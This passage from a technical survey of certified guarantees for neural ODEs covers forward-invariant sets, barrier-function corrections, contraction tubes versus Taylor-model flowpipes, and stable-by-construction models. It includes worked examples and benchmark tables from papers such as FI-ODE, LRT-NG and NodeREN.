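The Segway's state consists of its tilt angle, speed and tilt rate. Huang and colleagues trained a neural network controller together with the matrix $P$ to make the set $V \le 0.15$ invariant even if each of the eleven physical parameters differs from its assumed value by up to 2%. A Lipschitz constant for the combined physics and network is hard to obtain, so they used CROWN to bound $\dot V$ directly over ranges of states and parameters.

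They also simulated trajectories from 1,000 starting states, selected using an attack designed to make the vehicle leave the set. The table gives the percentage of trajectories that stayed inside. The linear-quadratic regulator is a standard linear controller, and MBP is an earlier neural controller whose guarantees apply to linear models with bounded disturbances.

| Controller | Assumed parameters | Adversarial parameters | Certificate |
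|---|---|---|---|
| Robust linear-quadratic regulator | 96.2 | 92.8 | none |
| Robust MBP | 94.3 | 93.6 | none |
| Ordinary training | 58.0 | 50.4 | none |
| LyaNet-style training | 90.2 | 52.6 | none |
| with adaptive sampling | 100 | 68.9 | assumed parameters only |
| with adversarial training | 100 | 97.8 | assumed parameters only |
| with both (FI-ODE) | 100 | 100 | all parameters within 2% |

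A certificate covers only the equation it was proved for. The controller with adaptive sampling alone has a valid proof of invariance for the assumed parameters, but almost a third of its trajectories left the set when the parameters changed. Certification took 3,285 seconds for the full range of parameters, compared with 3.1 seconds for the assumed ones.

### The image as a parameter

FI-ODE treats image classification as the same problem, with the image in the role of the physical parameters. The state $\eta$ is a list of class probabilities, and a small optimisation problem inside the vector field corrects the velocity so that the entries stay nonnegative and add up to 1. For an image of class $y$,

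$$V_y(\eta) = 1 - \big(\eta_y - \max_{i\ne y}\eta_i\big),$$

so $V_y < 1$ means that $y$ is the predicted class, and $V_y = 1$ is the decision boundary.

Every run starts from the uniform distribution, where all classes are tied, so the initial state lies on the decision boundary of every class. On the boundary of class $y$, the robust condition requires $\eta_y$ to grow faster than every entry tied with it. For any perturbation smaller than $\bar\varepsilon$, the state therefore moves into the region of class $y$ immediately and cannot return to the boundary.

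Here the certificate covers one starting state and a family of vector fields, one for each perturbed image, whereas in the Segway problem it covers many starting states. The predicted class is correct at every stopping time $T > 0$, and the proof does not require the Lipschitz constant of the flow map or the final margin. However, the inequality has to hold on the whole decision boundary, including states that no run from the uniform distribution would approach, so a robust image can fail the test at those states.

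The table gives accuracy in percent. The radii are Euclidean, and the attack is AutoAttack.

| Dataset | Radius | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.35 | 99.09 | 95.75 |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 99.35 | 98.83 | 81.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 78.34 | 67.45 | 42.27 |

The certified accuracies are well above those of Huang and colleagues' baseline, a monotone equilibrium network with a global Lipschitz bound. The radii are small, though. A perturbation of length 0.2 spread evenly over an MNIST image shifts each pixel by only 0.007. On CIFAR-10, about a quarter of the test images withstood the attack but received no certificate, so their robustness is unknown.

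High accuracy under attack does not prove robustness, as one ablation on CIFAR-10 shows. LyaNet with adaptive sampling but no limit on the Lipschitz constant had 82.83% clean accuracy and 74.81% accuracy under attack, both higher than FI-ODE's, but its certified accuracy was zero. With the Lipschitz limit but no adaptive sampling, LyaNet reached 41.43% certified accuracy, so most of the certified accuracy comes from the limit.

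### The cost of covering a boundary

The classification grid consists of probability vectors whose entries are multiples of $1/N$. Every point on the decision boundary has a grid point within $1/N$ in each coordinate. The results for CIFAR-10 show how much the density matters:

| $N$ | Grid points | Bound between points | Time (s) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 367,000 | Lipschitz | 1.03 | 0 |
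| 30 | 5.5 million | Lipschitz | 1.37 | 27.40 |
| 40 | 41.3 million | Lipschitz | 2.8 | 33.46 |
| 40 | 41.3 million | CROWN | 240 | 42.27 |

For this network, $L_V = \sqrt 2$ and $L_f = 1$, because its layers are orthogonal. At radius 0.141, the robust condition requires a margin of 0.20. With ten classes and $N = 40$, the nearest grid point can be 0.08 away, which adds roughly 0.11 to the margin required at the grid points. At $N = 20$, the added margin doubles, and no image passes.

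Ten probabilities that add up to 1 have nine degrees of freedom, and the decision boundary has eight. Halving the spacing of a fine grid therefore multiplies the number of boundary points by about $2^8 = 256$, although the actual factor from $N = 20$ to $N = 40$ is 113. With 100 classes, the boundary would have 98 dimensions and the factor would approach $2^{98}$, so a finer grid is not a practical remedy. Huang and colleagues list higher-dimensional systems as future work.

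Harapanahalli and Coogan (2024), in *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*, avoid the grid by choosing sets with flat faces. A box in $n$ dimensions has only $2n$ faces. Their method bounds the velocity component perpendicular to each face and checks its sign. If no component can point outwards, the box is invariant.

Boxes are too restrictive for most mechanical systems. Suppose that $\dot x_1 = x_2$ and $\dot x_2 = u$, where $x_1$ is a position, $x_2$ a velocity and $u$ the force. At the corner $(1, 1)$ of the square $|x_1| \le 1$, $|x_2| \le 1$, the position is increasing whatever the force, so no controller can make the square invariant. Adding the condition $|x_1 + x_2| \le 1$ cuts off that corner. With $u = -2x_1 - 3x_2$, the remaining hexagon is invariant:

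- On the face $x_1 = 1$, the new condition gives $x_2 \le 0$, so $\dot x_1 \le 0$.
- On the face $x_2 = 1$, it gives $x_1 \le 0$. Since $x_1 \ge -1$, we get $\dot x_2 = -2x_1 - 3 \le -1$.
- On the face $x_1 + x_2 = 1$, the sum changes at the rate $-2(x_1 + x_2) = -2$.

The opposite faces follow by symmetry. Harapanahalli and Coogan handle such sets by treating $x_1 + x_2$ as a third coordinate, which turns the hexagon into a slice of a three-dimensional box.

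On the Segway with 2% parameter changes, their method took 150 seconds, mostly spent compiling code, compared with 2,758 seconds for FI-ODE. Its certified set was much smaller, with a volume of 0.00152 compared with 0.158 for FI-ODE. They suspect this is because the shape of their polytope is fixed, whereas FI-ODE learns the shape of its ellipsoid. The method also scaled to a line of 28 vehicles with 56 state variables, for which training took 1,040 seconds after 478 seconds of setup. The number of cases in the Segway proof still grows exponentially with the number of parameters, because the proof splits the range of each of the eleven parameters in half, giving 2,048 combinations.

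### Changing the weights during the run

Instead of proving that a fixed network satisfies Nagumo's condition, one can correct the network whenever it is about to violate it. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Forward Invariance of Neural ODEs*, call their version of this idea invariance propagation. The user specifies a condition $h(x) \ge 0$, such as a minimum distance from an obstacle, and the method enforces

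$$\nabla h(x)\cdot f_\theta(x) + \alpha(h(x)) \ge 0,$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. Far from the boundary, $h$ may decrease quickly. As $h$ approaches zero the permitted rate also falls to zero, which gives Nagumo's condition on the boundary itself. A function $h$ used in this way is called a *barrier function*.

If the last layer of the vector field is linear, the inequality is linear in that layer's weights. At each solver step, a quadratic program finds the smallest change to the trained weights that satisfies the inequality. For example, take $\dot x = \theta$ with the trained value $\theta = 0.5$ and the requirement $x \le 1$. With $h = 1 - x$ and $\alpha(h) = h$, the inequality becomes $\theta \le 1 - x$. The model runs unchanged until $x = 0.5$ and then slows down, approaching 1 without reaching it.

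Weights in hidden layers enter the inequality nonlinearly. Xiao and colleagues therefore let these weights change continuously during the run and control their rate of change. Differentiating the condition once more gives an inequality that is linear in this control. The same method works for an external input.

In a test on spiral trajectories with forbidden regions, an ordinary neural ODE violated the specification and the corrected models did not. The mean squared error also fell from 0.51 to about 0.44 with corrections in the output layer, and to 0.39 with corrections in a hidden layer. In 100 simulated driving tests with noisy lidar, the method kept the vehicle clear of other vehicles while leaving less unnecessary distance than two existing safety filters did.

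The guarantee can fail in practice because the theorem assumes that the inequality holds at every moment, while the algorithm solves the program only once per step and keeps the result fixed until the next. In the example above, any step longer than 1 would carry the state past the limit. The correction also fails if the chosen weights have no influence on $\dot h$ at some state, for example when all the features they multiply are zero. Xiao and colleagues add that the method requires smooth activations and a specification known in advance. The second requirement rules out adversarial robustness, where the specification would be the correct label, which is not known in advance.

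### Certified sets in 2025 and 2026

Recent work increasingly starts from a network trained by someone else. *Extracting Forward Invariant Sets from Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) takes a learned barrier function that may be wrong in places and looks for an invariant subset of the set it defines. In one example, CROWN took 9.52 seconds and 125 partitions to find a region where the barrier condition holds, and a second algorithm extracted an invariant set from that region in 8.76 seconds. The second step uses an estimated Lipschitz constant of 0.78 for the dynamics, so the proof holds only if that estimate is an upper bound.

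Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, consider a regulator who has to certify a vendor's controller without changing it. They train an invertible network that maps the state space to new coordinates in which a box is likely to be invariant. The verifier α,β-CROWN then tries to prove that every state starting in the box is also in the box one control period later. If the proof succeeds, the inverse network maps the box to a curved invariant set in the original space. The method found such sets for all 45 test systems, while a baseline adapted from a method for a related problem found none.

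By itself, this discrete-time check proves only that the state is in the set at each sampling time, and a trajectory could leave briefly in between. FI-ODE has the opposite limitation, since its proof assumes a controller that reacts continuously, while a digital controller holds its command fixed between measurements.

Other methods learn the differential equation and the invariant set together. *Learning Locally Stable Neural ODEs and Their Regions of Attraction* (2026) constructs the vector field so that a sublevel set of a learned Lyapunov function is exactly the basin of attraction. *Safe-by-Design Learning via Energy-based Neural Networks* looks for a set that remains invariant under every input up to a chosen size and on which the outputs stay within a safe range. In both cases, invariance is proved for the learned equation. The proof applies to a physical system modelled by that equation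 only if it also accounts for the modelling error.

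## Contraction tubes compared with flowpipes

Forward invariance keeps trajectories inside a set but does not specify where in the set they are at a given time. A *contraction tube* locates them more precisely, using one simulated trajectory and a ball around it whose radius grows or shrinks at a rate bounded by the logarithmic norm. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2024), in *A Linear Differential Inclusion for Contraction Analysis to Known Trajectories*, credit the method to Maidens and Arcak. Fan, Kapinski, Jin and Mitra later automated it by bounding the Jacobian with interval arithmetic.

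### One trajectory and a growth rate

The algorithm starts from a ball of radius $r$ and works in short time steps of length $h$:

1. Compute the trajectory from the centre of the ball to the end of the step, with a bound $\epsilon$ on the numerical error.
2. Find a convex region, usually a box, that contains every trajectory from the ball for the whole step.
3. Find an upper bound $c$ on the logarithmic norm of the Jacobian over that region.
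4. Replace the radius $r$ with $e^{ch}r + \epsilon$.
5. Repeat with the new ball until the final time.

Step 4 applies the contraction theorem and adds the numerical error. The sign of $c$ determines whether the initial radius shrinks or grows. With no numerical error, a radius of 0.1 becomes 0.005 at $t = 3$ if $c = -1$, and about 40 if $c = +2$. Numerical errors shrink or grow in the same way. With $c = -1$, $h = 0.1$ and an error of $10^{-6}$ per step, they never add more than about $10^{-5}$ to the radius, however long the run.

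The rate is local, so a tube can certify perturbations that a global Lipschitz constant cannot. In the earlier example $\dot x = x - x^3$, trajectories separate only near 0, and a tube that starts at 0.5 with radius 0.1 never comes near 0. In the limit of short steps, its radius rises to about 0.115, then falls below 0.0001 by $t = 5$. For the classifier that outputs the sign of the final state, the tube certifies a perturbation of 0.1, compared with 0.007 for the Lipschitz certificate.

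### The circular step

The second step avoids circularity by guessing a region and then checking the guess. This is necessary because computing the bound $c$ requires a region that contains the trajectories, but $c$ is itself used to find where they go.

For the same equation, with a ball from 0.9 to 1.1 and a step of 0.1, the algorithm might guess that all trajectories stay between 0.8 and 1.2. The velocity in this interval lies between $-0.528$ and $0.288$, so during the step a trajectory can fall by at most 0.053 or rise by at most 0.029 before it leaves the interval. A trajectory that starts in the ball therefore stays between 0.847 and 1.129, which confirms the guess. The derivative $1 - 3x^2$ is at most $-1.15$ in this narrower range, so the ball's radius shrinks from 0.1 to 0.089. If the guess is not confirmed, the algorithm can shorten the step or enlarge the guessed interval.

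Flowpipes need a similar check. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, guess an interval for the error of a polynomial approximation, test whether one more iteration maps the guess into itself, and enlarge the guess if it doesn't. A simple flowpipe then carries its box into the next step, which causes the wrapping effect. A contraction tube uses the box only to bound the Jacobian and then discards it, though a loose box can still worsen the tube's bound by raising $c$.

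*TIRA* (Meyer, Devonport and Arcak, 2019) requires the user to supply an invariant region and a bound that holds throughout it, so the toolbox doesn't need to know the tube before computing the bound that determines it. It neglects the numerical error of the central trajectory, so its output is not strictly a proof. A network that is contracting by construction doesn't need the user to supply a region. For example, in the firing-rate network with $\mu_\infty(W) \le 0$, one simulation and the factor $e^{-t}$ give the whole tube.

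### Choosing the norm

A stable system can have a positive logarithmic norm if the underlying norm is poorly chosen. The oscillator $\dot x = y$, $\dot y = -4x$ moves each state around an ellipse once every $\pi$ time units. Its Euclidean logarithmic norm is 1.5, so the Euclidean tube is 111 times as wide after one turn. In the norm $\sqrt{4x^2 + y^2}$, the logarithmic norm is zero and the tube's size stays constant.

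Meyer and colleagues also implement a version with a separate width for each coordinate. It uses a matrix $C$ whose diagonal entries bound those of the Jacobian from above and whose off-diagonal entries bound their absolute values. The half-widths at time $t$ are then at most $e^{Ct}$ times the initial ones. For the earlier linear system with $-1$ on the diagonal and a single off-diagonal entry of 10, initial half-widths of 0.1 give bounds of 0.405 and 0.037 at $t = 1$, which are the exact half-widths. The unweighted infinity norm, with a growth rate of 9, gives a bound of 810 at the same time.

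Fan and colleagues search for a good weighted Euclidean norm by solving a semidefinite program for each segment of the trajectory. Each change of norm enlarges the enclosure, because the first ellipsoid in the new norm must contain the last one in the old norm. Frequent changes therefore bring back a form of wrapping.

Harapanahalli and Coogan improve the bound on the Jacobian instead. A tube only requires bounding the distance from each trajectory to the known one in the centre, whereas contraction bounds the distance between every pair. They move from the known state to another by changing one coordinate at a time rather than following a straight line. While one coordinate changes, the later ones keep their known values, so each column of the Jacobian needs a bound over a smaller set. With interval arithmetic, the resulting matrix is never wider than the ordinary interval Jacobian.

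One of their examples is

$$\dot x_1 = -x_1, \qquad \dot x_2 = -x_2 - x_1x_2.$$

The ordinary Jacobian contains the entry $-x_2$, so the 1-norm test proves contraction only where $|x_2| < 1$. If the known trajectory is the equilibrium at the origin, the new method evaluates that entry at $x_2 = 0$. The method then proves that, in the region $x_1 \ge -0.5$, the 1-norm distance to the origin shrinks at a rate of at least 0.5, however large $x_2$ is.

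Another test used a robot arm with four state variables, from $t = 0$ to 10. The ordinary Jacobian and the new matrix both gave usable tubes for initial radii of 0.01 and 0.02, but only the new matrix did at 0.04. The semidefinite program had to cover $2^6 = 64$ corner matrices because six entries of the Jacobian vary. A fully connected vector field with ten states can have 100 varying entries, and therefore $2^{100}$ corners. The unweighted infinity norm avoids this problem because its worst case combines the largest value of each diagonal entry with the largest absolute value of each off-diagonal entry.

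### LRT and LRT-NG

A logarithmic-norm bound adds up the worst growth rate at every moment, even if the direction of growth keeps changing. *Lagrangian Reachability* (Cyranka, Islam and colleagues, 2017) instead bounds the Jacobian $F$ of the flow map, which satisfies $\dot F = Df(x(t))\,F$. Its tool, LRT, computes an interval matrix that contains $F$ for every starting point in the initial ball. The new radius is the initial radius times the largest factor by which any matrix in that interval can stretch a vector. For the oscillator above, the exact Euclidean factor never exceeds 2. For a system with $n$ states, the method must solve a further $n^2$ differential equations, all with interval arithmetic. Cyranka and colleagues expected it to do well on systems with stable long-run behaviour.

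Gruenbacher, Cyranka and colleagues (2020), in *Lagrangian Reachtubes*, introduced a successor, LRT-NG, that chooses the norm with a formula. Let $\|A_kx\|$ be the norm at step $k$, and let $\hat F_k$ be the Jacobian of the flow over that step at the centre of the ball. The next norm uses

$$A_k = A_{k-1}\hat F_k^{-1}.$$

The linearised flow then maps the old ellipsoid exactly onto the new one, with a stretching factor of 1. Gruenbacher and colleagues prove that this choice minimises the ellipsoid's volume for the linearisation at the centre. If the flow stretches a disc tenfold in one direction and shrinks it tenfold in the other, the resulting ellipse has the same area as the original disc, while a disc large enough to contain it has 100 times that area. In a nonlinear system, the computed factor is above 1 because $F$ varies across the ball and interval arithmetic widens the result.

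LRT-NG computes a Euclidean ball as well as an ellipsoid. Rounding and interval arithmetic affect the two bounds differently, so part of the ellipsoid may lie outside the ball. All trajectories lie in both, so the tool keeps only the intersection. A smaller set narrows the range of Jacobians in the next step, so the benefit accumulates. LRT-NG also restarts the central trajectory from a single point at each step and adds its numerical error to the radius, instead of propagating a small box around the centre.

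The comparison includes CAPD, a library that encloses trajectories using the flow's Jacobian, and Flow\*, a flowpipe tool based on *Taylor models*. A Taylor model is a polynomial in the initial state and time plus an interval that bounds the error. The table gives the smallest average volume each tool achieved at the orders tested. A failure means the volume blew up before the stated horizon.

| System (dimensions) | Horizon | LRT-NG | Flow\* | CAPD | LRT |
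|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brusselator, a chemical reaction (2) | 9 | $1.4\times10^{-4}$ | $9.8\times10^{-5}$ | $3.6\times10^{-4}$ | $6.1\times10^{-4}$ |
| Van der Pol oscillator (2) | 40 | $4.1\times10^{-4}$ | $3.5\times10^{-4}$ | $1.5\times10^{-3}$ | $3.7\times10^{-3}$ |
| Robot arm (4) | 40 | $7.9\times10^{-11}$ | $8.7\times10^{-10}$ | $1.1\times10^{-9}$ | failed |
| Cartpole, linear controller (4) | 10 | $7.2\times10^{-17}$ | $7\times10^{-13}$ | $2.6\times10^{-13}$ | failed |
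| Quadcopter (17) | 2 | $9.3\times10^{-56}$ | $9.7\times10^{-25}$ | $1.7\times10^{-31}$ | failed |
| Cartpole, neural ODE controller (12) | 1 | $3.9\times10^{-27}$ | failed | failed | failed |
| Cartpole, LTC controller (12) | 0.35 | $4.5\times10^{-33}$ | failed | failed | failed |

Comparing volumes exaggerates differences in high dimensions. For the robot arm, an elevenfold advantage in volume over Flow\* is a factor of 1.8 per dimension. For the quadcopter, CAPD's volume is about $10^{24}$ times larger than LRT-NG's, or 27 times per dimension.

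The last two rows are the neural ODEs. In both, eight neurons whose states follow their own differential equations control a cart that balances a pole. LTC stands for liquid time-constant, a type of network in which a neuron's reaction speed depends on its input. With the first controller, neither Flow\* nor CAPD got past $t = 0.135$, while LRT-NG reached $t = 1$. The result for the second is less clear because the paper's text gives LRT-NG a horizon of 0.57 and its table gives 0.35. CAPD reached almost 0.33, so if the table is right, LRT-NG's advantage is very small.

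These problems are also modest, with an initial radius of 0.0001, and LRT-NG needed 100,000 steps to cover one unit of time. Gruenbacher and colleagues report that LRT-NG was moderately faster than Flow\* and that CAPD was much faster than both, but they don't give times. They tested orders of at most four, though Taylor methods can use much higher ones, so different settings might have let Flow\* and CAPD run for longer.

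### Changing the shape continuously

LRT-NG updates its norm once per step. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2025), in *Parametric Reachable Sets Via Controlled Dynamical Embeddings*, let the shape change continuously and calculate how fast the radius must grow to compensate. For an ellipsoid, let $\bar x(t)$ be the central trajectory, $\alpha(t)$ an invertible matrix and $z = \alpha(x - \bar x)$. Write the difference in velocity as $f(x) - f(\bar x) = M(x - \bar x)$, where $M$ lies in a known set of matrices. The product rule then gives

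$$\dot z = \big(\dot\alpha\,\alpha^{-1} + \alpha M\alpha^{-1}\big)\,z.$$

The length of $z$ grows at most at the rate of the logarithmic norm of the matrix in brackets, so any smooth $\alpha(t)$ is valid if the radius grows at the largest such rate. A constant $\alpha$ gives the ordinary contraction tube in a fixed norm.

A better choice is $\dot\alpha = -\alpha J$, where $J$ is the Jacobian at the centre. The matrix in brackets becomes $\alpha(M - J)\alpha^{-1}$, which contains only the difference between the true dynamics and their linearisation. In a linear system this difference is zero, so the radius stays constant and the ellipsoid is exact. In a nonlinear system the radius cannot decrease, but the ellipsoid can shrink as $\alpha$ changes.

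This also explains why tubes tend to fail suddenly. $M - J$ is roughly proportional to the size of the set, so if $\alpha$ does not shrink the set, the radius follows an equation like $\dot r = kr^2$, whose solution becomes infinite at $t = 1/(kr(0))$. With $k = 1$, the radius becomes infinite at $t = 10$ if it starts at 0.1, and at $t = 5$ if it starts at 0.2.

Harapanahalli and Coogan propagated a polygon around one full cycle of a weakly nonlinear Van der Pol oscillator in 0.0076 seconds, not counting compilation. Computing ellipsoids for a robot arm up to $t = 10$ took 18.6 seconds, because the method solved a semidefinite program at each of 1,000 time steps.

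*Efficient Norm-Based Reachable Sets via Iterative Dynamic Programming* (2025), by the same two researchers, treats the change in shape as a control input and optimises it to minimise the tube's final volume. Each iteration simulates the tube forwards, works backwards to find how earlier changes in shape would affect the final volume, and adjusts those changes. Every iteration that reaches the final time gives a valid tube, so a user can stop whenever the tube is tight enough.

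For the robot arm, they used an initial radius 2.5 times the largest in their 2024 test, which makes the initial volume 39 times larger. The tube first reached $t = 10$ after five iterations, and all 20 iterations took 7.5 seconds. A more strongly nonlinear Van der Pol oscillator needed 1,500 iterations and 23.8 seconds to reach $t = 7$, and the linearised choice of $\alpha$ alone failed before then. The optimised tube allows more error early on to get a smaller set at the end.

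Both 2025 papers compute the centre, shape and radius with ordinary numerical solvers, including Euler's method with a step of 0.01. The theorems apply to exact solutions, so a strict proof would also need the error term $\epsilon$ from the basic algorithm. LRT-NG includes such a term.

### What a flowpipe can represent

Reachable sets are often not convex, so a ball or ellipsoid cannot match their shape. The earlier example $\dot x = 0$, $\dot y = x^2$ bends the segment from $x = -1$ to $x = 1$ into a parabola. The Euclidean logarithmic norm of its Jacobian is $|x|$, which is at most 1 on this segment, so a tube with the fixed Euclidean norm expands at rate 1 and reaches a radius of about 2.7 at $t = 1$. The solution $y(t) = y(0) + x(0)^2t$ is a polynomial of degree 3 in the initial state and time, so a Taylor model of degree 3 represents the parabola exactly.

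This flexibility becomes expensive in high dimensions. A polynomial of degree 4 in $n$ variables has

$$\binom{n+4}{4}$$

coefficients, and a Taylor model needs such a polynomial for every component of the state. That is 1,001 coefficients per component for 10 variables and about 4.6 million for 100. A ball in 100 dimensions needs only a centre and a radius, or 101 numbers. An ellipsoid also needs a matrix, which brings the total to about 5,000 numbers if the matrix is symmetric.

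Shen and Chou keep only terms that are linear in the initial state, with an optional correction that multiplies them by time. Storage then grows only with $n^2$, and the fixed format suits graphics processors. Their tool, DiffReach, combines these flowpipes with CROWN bounds for the neural networks, and they report experiments with up to 72 dimensions. But this simplification loses the main geometric advantage of Taylor models. At any fixed time, the enclosure is a linear image of a box plus an error interval, so it is convex and cannot follow the parabola either.

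### When each method does better

If a system expands in one direction and contracts in another, a ball has to grow at the fastest expansion rate in every direction. For $\dot x = 2x$, $\dot y = -y$ and an initial radius of 0.1, the true reachable set at $t = 3$ is an ellipse with half-axes of 40 and 0.005, while a Euclidean tube is a disc of radius 40. A box flowpipe and an ellipsoid that follows the linearised flow both track the two widths separately. Flowpipes therefore have the greatest advantage over adaptive ellipsoids when the expansion is nonlinear and bends the set.

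This bending matters more for larger initial sets. In a model of a heart cell with an initial radius of 0.0001, LRT-NG produced the tightest tube of the tools that Gruenbacher and colleagues compared. With a radius of 0.001, its tube was the first to blow up, while Flow\*'s stayed tight up to $t = 10$.

Flowpipes also do better over short horizons, because a polynomial is accurate near its starting time and contraction has had little time to act. In the table above, Flow\* has the smallest volume for the Brusselator at a horizon of 9. But it blew up before $t = 10$, while CAPD lasted until 19.1 and LRT-NG until 22.6.

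A neural ODE classifier usually stops at $T = 1$, and this short horizon favours flowpipes. But its state may have hundreds of dimensions, which makes high-degree polynomials impractical. For a small unconstrained network, a flowpipe is the better first choice. If the network is contracting by construction, computing the tube takes little more work than one simulation, and its radius cannot grow without bound.

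### Combining the two

A growth rate can also be used to improve a flowpipe without being part of the proof. *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2023) uses the rate to decide when to split a box into smaller ones. The algorithm follows a box for part of the interval between two control updates, measures how much it has widened, and extrapolates to the end of the interval. If the predicted width exceeds a limit, the algorithm goes back to the start of the interval and splits the box. With exponential growth, for example, a box that widens by 10% in the first tenth of the interval would end at 2.6 times its initial width.

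This concentrates the splitting where and when boxes expand fastest. A wrong prediction can waste computation, but the result stays valid because an interval method still encloses every piece. The algorithm can also reuse its bounds on the neural network when it splits a box further, instead of running the network verifier again. On one benchmark, Harapanahalli and colleagues report a 33% improvement in accuracy in a quarter of the time that leading partitioning methods needed. Splitting still takes a lot of computation in high dimensions, as do the grids that FI-ODE uses.

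Zhang and Yap (2026), in *Taylor Tube Method for Validated IVP*, use the logarithmic norm in the proof itself. Their solver first encloses all trajectories for a whole step, which settles the circular problem, and bounds the logarithmic norm by $\bar\mu$ over that enclosure. It then computes two sets for the end of the step. One is a standard Taylor enclosure, and the other is a ball of radius

$$r_0e^{\bar\mu h} + \delta,$$

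where $r_0$ is the initial radius and $\delta$ bounds the error of the approximate central trajectory. The true states lie in both sets, so the solver keeps the intersection.

The table compares the solver with and without these balls, using polynomials of degree 19. The volume ratio is the largest improvement that Zhang and Yap measured in a single step. The times are for complete runs.

| System (dimensions) | Volume ratio in one step | Time without balls (s) | Time with balls (s) |
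|---|---|---|---|
| Volterra (2) | 1.85 | 19.3 | 7.06 |
| Van der Pol (2) | 2.09 | 35.28 | 34.10 |
| Asymptote (2) | 2.24 | 51.85 | 51.14 |
| Lorenz (3) | 1.001 | 1.75 | 0.274 |
| Rössler (3) | 2.12 | 0.370 | 0.111 |

The logarithmic norm was positive in every one-step test, so the balls can help even where the system is not contracting. The improvement in one step poorly predicts the overall speedup. For the Lorenz system, the balls barely reduced the volume in the one-step test but made the complete run six times faster. The final number of boxes was almost the same with and without the balls (about 4,100 for the Van der Pol oscillator), so the time saved came from less work per box.

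## Stability by construction or verified after training

Tubes and flowpipes take a trained network as given. A stability proof can instead come from the way the network is built, or from a check of its vector field after training. Three routes are in use, and they prove different things:

- A *construction* is a formula that yields a stable system for every choice of weights. The proof is complete before training begins and usually covers the whole state space.
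- A *penalty*, such as the contractivity penalties described earlier, rewards stability at sampled states during training. It proves nothing on its own.
- *Verification after training* leaves the network unconstrained and then tries to prove the stability inequality over a chosen region. The attempt can fail even if the inequality is true.

### Projecting a vector field

Manek and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Stable Deep Dynamics Models*, train two networks together. One computes a nominal vector field $\hat f$, and the other a Lyapunov function $V$. Wherever $\hat f$ would let $V$ fall too slowly, the model subtracts the smallest correction that restores the required rate $\alpha$:

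$$f(x) = \hat f(x) - \nabla V(x)\,\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\nabla V(x)\cdot\hat f(x) + \alpha V(x)\big)}{\|\nabla V(x)\|^2}.$$

With $V = x_1^2 + x_2^2$ and $\alpha = 1$, the state $(1, 0)$ has $V = 1$ and $\nabla V = (2, 0)$. A nominal velocity of $(0.5, 1)$ would make $V$ rise at rate 1, but $V$ must fall at a rate of at least 1. The excess is 2, so the correction is $(2,0)\cdot 2/4 = (1, 0)$. Subtracting it gives a velocity of $(-0.5, 1)$, with the second component unchanged. A nominal velocity of $(-3, 1)$ already meets the condition, so it needs no correction.

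The formula divides by $\|\nabla V\|^2$, so $V$ must have no stationary point except the equilibrium at the origin. Manek and Kolter therefore use an input-convex network $g$, whose weights between hidden layers are nonnegative and whose activations are convex and nondecreasing. They set

$$V(x) = \sigma\big(g(x) - g(0)\big) + \epsilon\|x\|^2,$$

where $\sigma$ is a smoothed ReLU. This function is convex and has its only minimum at the origin. If $V \le M\|x\|^2$, integrating $\dot V \le -\alpha V$ gives

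$$\|x(t)\| \le \sqrt{M/\epsilon}\;e^{-\alpha t/2}\,\|x(0)\|,$$

even for a network with random weights. The theorem also claims to cover a variant that first warps the state with an invertible network. There $V$ need not be convex, so the proof's lower bound on the gradient no longer follows.

The guarantee has two practical limits. First, the fraction is 0/0 at the origin, and the field jumps there unless $\hat f(0) = 0$. For example, with the constant nominal field $(1, 0)$ and the same $V$, the velocity is $(1, 0)$ at $(-0.01, 0)$ but almost zero at $(0.01, 0)$. Second, the proof applies to exact solutions, so a numerical solver can still increase $V$. An Euler step longer than 0.8 does so from $(1, 0)$ with velocity $(-0.5, 1)$.

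Manek and Kolter tested their stable model on simulated damped pendulums with several links. With eight links, the errors of both the stable model and an ordinary network grew at first. The ordinary network's error kept growing over about 1,000 time steps, while the stable model's error fell towards the end. This fall is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because the true pendulum and the stable model both come to rest at the same point, so the error must eventually vanish even if the model takes the wrong path.

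The guarantee doesn't extend to the distance between two trajectories. The earlier spiral, in which the distance between neighbouring trajectories grew by a factor of 25, satisfies $\dot V = -2V$ for $V = \|x\|^2$, so the projection with that $V$ and any $\alpha$ up to 2 leaves it unchanged. The model class therefore contains systems that have an exponentially stable equilibrium but no useful Lipschitz bound.

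Later work adapts the projection to other settings. *Learning Dynamics Models with Stable Invariant Sets* (2020) makes a set attracting instead of a point. In discrete time, according to *Almost Surely Stable Deep Dynamics* (2021), the correction has a closed form if $V$ is convex, but otherwise requires solving an equation numerically. *Scalable and Efficient Continual Learning from Demonstration* (2023) uses the projected model for robot motions and generates its weights with a second network. *Data-Driven Control with Inherent Lyapunov Stability* (2023) learns a controller along with the model and $V$. Its guarantee covers the learned model under that controller, but not the physical system where it differs from the model.

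### Contracting models from free parameters

Martinelli, Galimberti and colleagues (2023), in *Unconstrained Parametrization of Dissipative and Contracting Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, build in contraction itself. Their model, NodeREN, has a state $x$, an input $u$ and a layer of neurons $w$:

$$\dot x = Ax + B_1w + B_2u + b_x, \qquad w = \sigma(C_1x + D_{11}w + D_{12}u + b_v).$$

The model is a continuous-time version of the recurrent equilibrium network, in which $w$ is the output of a deep equilibrium network. Martinelli and colleagues make $D_{11}$ strictly lower triangular, so each neuron depends only on those before it and the model can compute them in order without a fixed-point solver.

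With activation slopes in $[0,1]$, the argument behind Gokhale and colleagues' test applies again. The model is contracting if there are a positive definite $P$ and a positive diagonal $\Lambda$ with

$$\begin{pmatrix} -A^\top P - PA & -C_1^\top\Lambda - PB_1 \\ -\Lambda C_1 - B_1^\top P & 2\Lambda - \Lambda D_{11} - D_{11}^\top\Lambda \end{pmatrix} \succ 0.$$

Enforcing this directly would mean solving semidefinite programs throughout training. The alternative is to choose the large matrix first and read the weights off it:

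1. Take any square matrix $X$ and form $H = X^\top X + \epsilon I$, which has only positive eigenvalues. Split it into blocks $H_{11}$, $H_{12}$ and $H_{22}$.
2. Choose any positive definite $P$ and any square matrix $Y$, and set $A = P^{-1}(-\tfrac12H_{11} + Y - Y^\top)$.
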